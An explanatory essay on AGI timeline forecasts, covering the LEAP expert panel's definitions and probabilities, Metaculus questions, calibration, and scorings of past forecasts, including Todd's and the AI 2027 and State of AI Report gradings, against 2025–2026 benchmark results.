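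When a question asks for a quantity, panellists give three numbers. For the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the median expert gave a middle estimate of 18% and a 25% chance that the figure would be below 9%. The three numbers let the institute separate each panellist's uncertainty from the disagreement between panellists. Murphy and colleagues found that the two contribute almost equally to the spread of forecasts, so about half of the spread would remain even if all the experts gave the same middle estimate.

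### An 80% chance, and a median of 2050

In the panel's eighth round, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

1. In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
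2. Running it costs at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

This is a much higher standard than Competent AGI, which requires only median skill at most mental tasks. It is lower than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in that the system needs no robot body and may cost more than a person. Because the system is measured against the professionals of 2025, the threshold does not rise as AI helps workers improve.

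Other versions of the definition also circulate. A footnote on the institute's own page describes a system that beats the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean commentary, leaves out the words "every occupation". Under Lee's version, a system that could not translate at all might still qualify if it did 90% of all non-physical tasks well, though it would fail under the full definition.

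The institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panellists will agree that such a system exists. The median expert and the median superforecaster both said 80%. The institute then asked when this would happen, assuming it happens before 2100. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

The condition makes these dates earlier than an ordinary median would be. The experts' dates leave out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees in this century, and putting it back lowers every probability by a fifth:

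| By | Chance if agreed AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, interpolating linearly between the rows for 2050 and 2065. This date is approximate because the overall chance is a product of medians that may come from different people. Still, reporting that experts give AGI an even chance by 2050 would be wrong by several years.

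The question is also about agreement, so AGI could exist for years before most panellists accepted that it did. Questions about other people's opinions are easy to misread. In its first round, LEAP asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average expert's answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. It corrected its wording after readers on an online forum objected that someone could be certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", and therefore certain that most would not. The AGI question avoids this problem because panellists answer it with a probability.

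### Metaculus and its two questions

Metaculus, a prediction site open to anyone, has two long-running questions about AGI, each of which requires a single system to pass four tests.

| | "Weakly general" AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating a person | Pass a typed Turing test | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, against judges trying to expose it |
| Language or knowledge | Score 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | Average 90% on a broad set of exam questions, with at least 75% in each subject |
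| Mathematics or programming | Reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics part of the SAT, an American school exam | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Game or physical task | Explore the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after under 100 hours of play | Assemble a complicated model car from instructions, given a suitable robot body |
| Median on 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

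The four-year gap between the medians probably comes mostly from the model car and the harder Turing test, since language models already do well on written exams. Neither question requires a system to do a job. A machine could pass all eight tests and still be a mediocre tax adviser, so the 2032 median does not contradict LEAP's 2050. The "weakly general" date may also partly depend on how long it takes before someone runs the tests, since a developer has little commercial reason to try *Montezuma's Revenge* under exactly these conditions.

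Both medians have moved much earlier. The median for weakly general AI fell from the early 2040s to the late 2020s in a few months of 2022 and has changed little since. In 2020 forecasters thought the first general system was roughly 50 years away. By 2025 their median was 2031, and it has since moved slightly later. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) finds that, among the prominent individuals it tracks, nearly everyone who changed a forecast during 2025 moved it later, while everyone who changed one between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

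80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed the forecasts of five kinds of expert. All five groups had moved their dates earlier in recent years, and 80,000 Hours judged none of them especially reliable.

### Why AGI itself cannot test a forecaster

*Calibration* is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of 100 unrelated events, about 70 of them should happen. Calibration is hard to judge from a small sample. With 20 such events, the expected number is 14, but anything from 10 to 18 would be unremarkable.

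AGI will arrive once, if at all. Suppose one forecaster gives it a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 and another gives it 40%. If it hasn't arrived by then, the result favours the first forecaster by a factor of only 1.5, because the two gave that outcome chances of 90% and 60%. If it has arrived, the result favours the second by a factor of four, but it doesn't show that the first was badly calibrated, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. A forecast that AGI will arrive, with no date attached, can never be proved wrong.

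Old predictions still give some reason to distrust forecasts. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford, and Kaj Sotala published a study of 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some from the 1950s. More than a third put it about 15 to 25 years ahead. Experts and non-experts gave similar dates, and predictions that had already failed were much like those whose dates had not yet passed. We would expect this pattern if people were guessing, and choosing dates close enough to be interesting but too far off to be proved wrong soon.

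LEAP's medians, 21 and 24 years ahead, fall in the same range. This does not prove that the panel is guessing, and other recent forecasts have not stayed a fixed number of years away. In the AI Impacts surveys, the expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18 between 2016 and 2024. Still, the only way to learn whether today's forecasters are better than past ones is to score their forecasts on questions that have since been resolved.

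### Todd's scoring of October 2026

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours and a member of the LEAP panel, compared forecasts, including his own, with the previous 18 months of progress. His own came from his LEAP answers and a 2025 article arguing that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. He found that company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, since what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

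The table shows some of these forecasts alongside the results. FrontierMath is the set of research-level mathematics problems mentioned earlier, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of hard programming problems.

| Question | Forecasts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score | Median LEAP expert: 75% by 2030; Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro score | Median LEAP expert: 14% in 2026; Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025, according to Todd |
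| METR time horizon at 80% success | LEAP experts and superforecasters: about 3.5 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks assisted by AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. Early in 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the faster trend continued. He had also misjudged how scores rise. On many tests a model that goes from 2% to 4% has made about as much progress as one that goes from 10% to 20%, so a low score can climb quickly even if the underlying pace is steady.

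The LiveCodeBench result is less certain than the table suggests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives 33% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, probably because it used a different batch of problems. A reader's comment on that page points out that 33% meant five problems out of 15. The previous four best models had solved one problem each, and two of them had solved the same one. GPT-5.2 was clearly better, but each problem was worth almost seven percentage points, so the jump looks larger than it was. Even so, 33% was the score the median expert had expected at the end of 2030.

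The institute had already reported, in a separate paper of September 2025, that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The panel's latest answers may also underestimate progress. In spring 2026 the median expert gave 2030 as the date by which a model would have an even chance of reaching an eight-hour horizon at 80% success. Going from just over three hours to eight takes 1.4 doublings, which would happen by early 2027 even at METR's slow estimate of 196 days per doubling.

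The largest surprise was in mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, researchers' median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. Todd treated OpenAI's proposed Navier–Stokes solution as evidence that this date was too late, although mathematicians had not yet validated the solution.

The median LEAP expert had given a 60% chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially help to, by 2040. That forecast is consistent with some chance of this happening in 2026, so an early result alone would not make it wrong. How surprised the expert should be depends on how likely they thought it was in 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance by December 2027, so his miss is easier to measure.

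### How far to trust the scoring

Todd concludes that most people underestimated AI progress. That seems right for benchmarks, but for several reasons the evidence is weaker than a long list of wrong forecasts would make it appear.

One is the date of the scoring, since Todd wrote in October and many of the forecasts were for the end of 2026. Scoring before the deadline catches underestimates sooner than overestimates. A forecast that a score would reach 32% by December had clearly been too low once a model scored 40%, but a forecast that was too high could not be shown to be wrong until December. Todd's own median for AI company revenue, $225 billion by the end of the year, may turn out to be too high.

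The answers to the questions also depend on one another. If AI research goes faster than expected, scores in mathematics and programming will probably both beat the forecasts, and revenue may too. Five such misses are closer to one large miss than to five independent ones. Todd's formal record is also short. Three of his LEAP forecasts fell within the ranges he gave and two were much too slow, and he describes the numbers in his earlier article as informal.

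Forecasters have not always underestimated progress on benchmarks. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a survey of forecasts for 2025 in which the pooled forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue, and too high on public attention to AI. The people who took that survey may have followed AI unusually closely.

Company leaders look worse in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), a small collection of well-known predictions. Of its five forecasts settled by September, only one had come true, the prediction that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's claim that it would write 90% of code by then. The ledger counts a forecast that comes true a year late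 as a miss, whereas Todd treats a delay of up to a year as slight optimism. Its compilers also sought the loudest predictions, which are unlikely to be typical.

A forecast's grade can also depend on the test chosen. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, and that hospitals should stop training them. The ledger lists his forecast as wrong because the number of American radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That increase is good evidence against his advice about training, but it doesn't settle whether AI had become better than radiologists at reading scans.

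### Grading a scenario

The AI Futures Project published its scenario "AI 2027" in April 2025 with enough numbers that readers could check it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the project judged its description of AI agents in 2025 broadly accurate. But it found a closer race than predicted, with the leading American company zero to two months ahead of its rivals instead of three to nine. On the numerical predictions, it put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026 its estimate was about 75%, and Todd cites a later range of 70–90%.

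At 65% of the predicted pace, changes that the scenario fitted into 12 months take about 18. An event it placed in December 2027 would happen around May 2029, or around November 2028 at 75% of the predicted pace. These estimates assume that the ratio of actual to predicted pace stays the same, but it has been rising.

The figure also combines revenue, which grew faster than the scenario predicted, with other measures that fell behind. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The figure also doesn't show that the most dramatic part of the scenario, in which AI research speeds itself up, will follow at the same reduced pace.

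Todd counts "AI 2027" among the most accurate forecasts, even though it predicted faster progress than occurred. Most other forecasters underestimated progress by a larger margin.

### "AGI 2027."

The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends with predictions for the next 12 months, and the following year's edition grades them. The State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 predictions graded since 2018. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if each partial hit counts as half.

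Predictions about industry did best, scoring 75% in a July analysis that allowed half points, while those about investment and geopolitics scored 38%. The report attributes its misses more to wrong timing than to wrong direction. In 2018, for example, it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between America and China within a year. The prediction failed, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls.

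Hit rates like these don't measure calibration, because the predictions have no probabilities attached. A 48% hit rate would be excellent if each event had a 20% chance of happening, but poor if each had an 80% chance. The report similarly notes that predictions that nothing unusual will happen would score well but be uninformative. Forecasters who grade their own predictions can also be too generous. One prediction was that new audio tools would attract more than 100,000 *developers*, and the report marked it a hit because two companies each claimed more than a million *users*.

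By his own count, the sceptic Marcus got 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 right. He reports this score in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, where he also predicts that AGI will not arrive in 2026 or 2027.

The *State of AI Report* made the opposite prediction in its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026). The last of its nine forecasts for the coming year reads in full: "AGI 2027." It includes no definition or test, so in a year one reader could say that AGI had arrived and another that it was far off, and neither could prove the other wrong. Lee points out that the other eight forecasts describe events someone could look for, such as a card company's rule about purchases by AI agents, although some would be hard to judge.

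Lee also defends leaving out a definition, on the grounds that the choice of definition largely decides the answer. A strict one like LEAP's gives a late date, and a loose one lets people say that AGI is already here. But that is a reason to publish several forecasts, each with its own definition. The report emphasizes checking its claims, yet nobody can check its most ambitious one without a definition.

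### Does a good year on benchmarks say anything about AGI?

There is a reasonable case that faster progress on benchmarks than forecasters expected is evidence that AGI will arrive sooner. People who expect AGI soon usually say that current methods will keep improving quickly, while many people who expect it late have said that progress will slow. The last two years have favoured the first group. If a forecaster's late date for AGI rested on a belief that AI would not reach 75% on FrontierMath until 2030, a score of 94% in 2026 is a good reason to move the date earlier, though it doesn't settle when AGI will arrive.

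However, LEAP's members have changed their views only modestly. In 2025 and again in 2026, they rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 8 represents the impact of a technology like electricity and 10 represents that of the rise of humans. The average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

One objection to relying on benchmark results is that test questions differ from jobs. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that METR's best-known graph covers only software tasks and requires only 50% success, so it is weak evidence of general intelligence or reliability. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that their AI systems manage much shorter pieces of real research work than the benchmark trends suggest, and that the gap is widening. Benchmarks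 favour tasks that a computer can mark, while much real work has no clear right answer. Naam had little data from Anthropic, where METR found that progress had sped up, so his conclusion may not hold for every company.

In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania distinguishes the prediction that AI will improve very fast, which he thinks has clearly come true, from the prediction that it will transform the world. The scoring supports this distinction, because forecasters who were better at predicting AI's progress were not better at predicting its effects. Superforecasters did worst on benchmarks, but like most forecasters they expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none.

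A forecast with sound premises can still give a poor date. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews the forecast Ajeya Cotra made in 2020, which was based on computing power. It finds that her main assumptions held up remarkably well, but that her median of about 2050 now looks some twenty years too late. The judgment about the date depends on other people's forecasts, since by most definitions AGI has not arrived. If it arrives in 2050, her date will have been more accurate than the newer ones.

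So the benchmark record should count against forecasters who expected slow progress on benchmarks, and somewhat in favour of earlier AGI dates. It doesn't show how long AI will take to get from solving set problems to outperforming a top professional in every office job. Forecasts about the abilities AI still lacks would be a better guide. The *State of AI Report* has one on the same list as "AGI 2027". It is that within a year an AI agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of work for customers, without an upgrade to its model.
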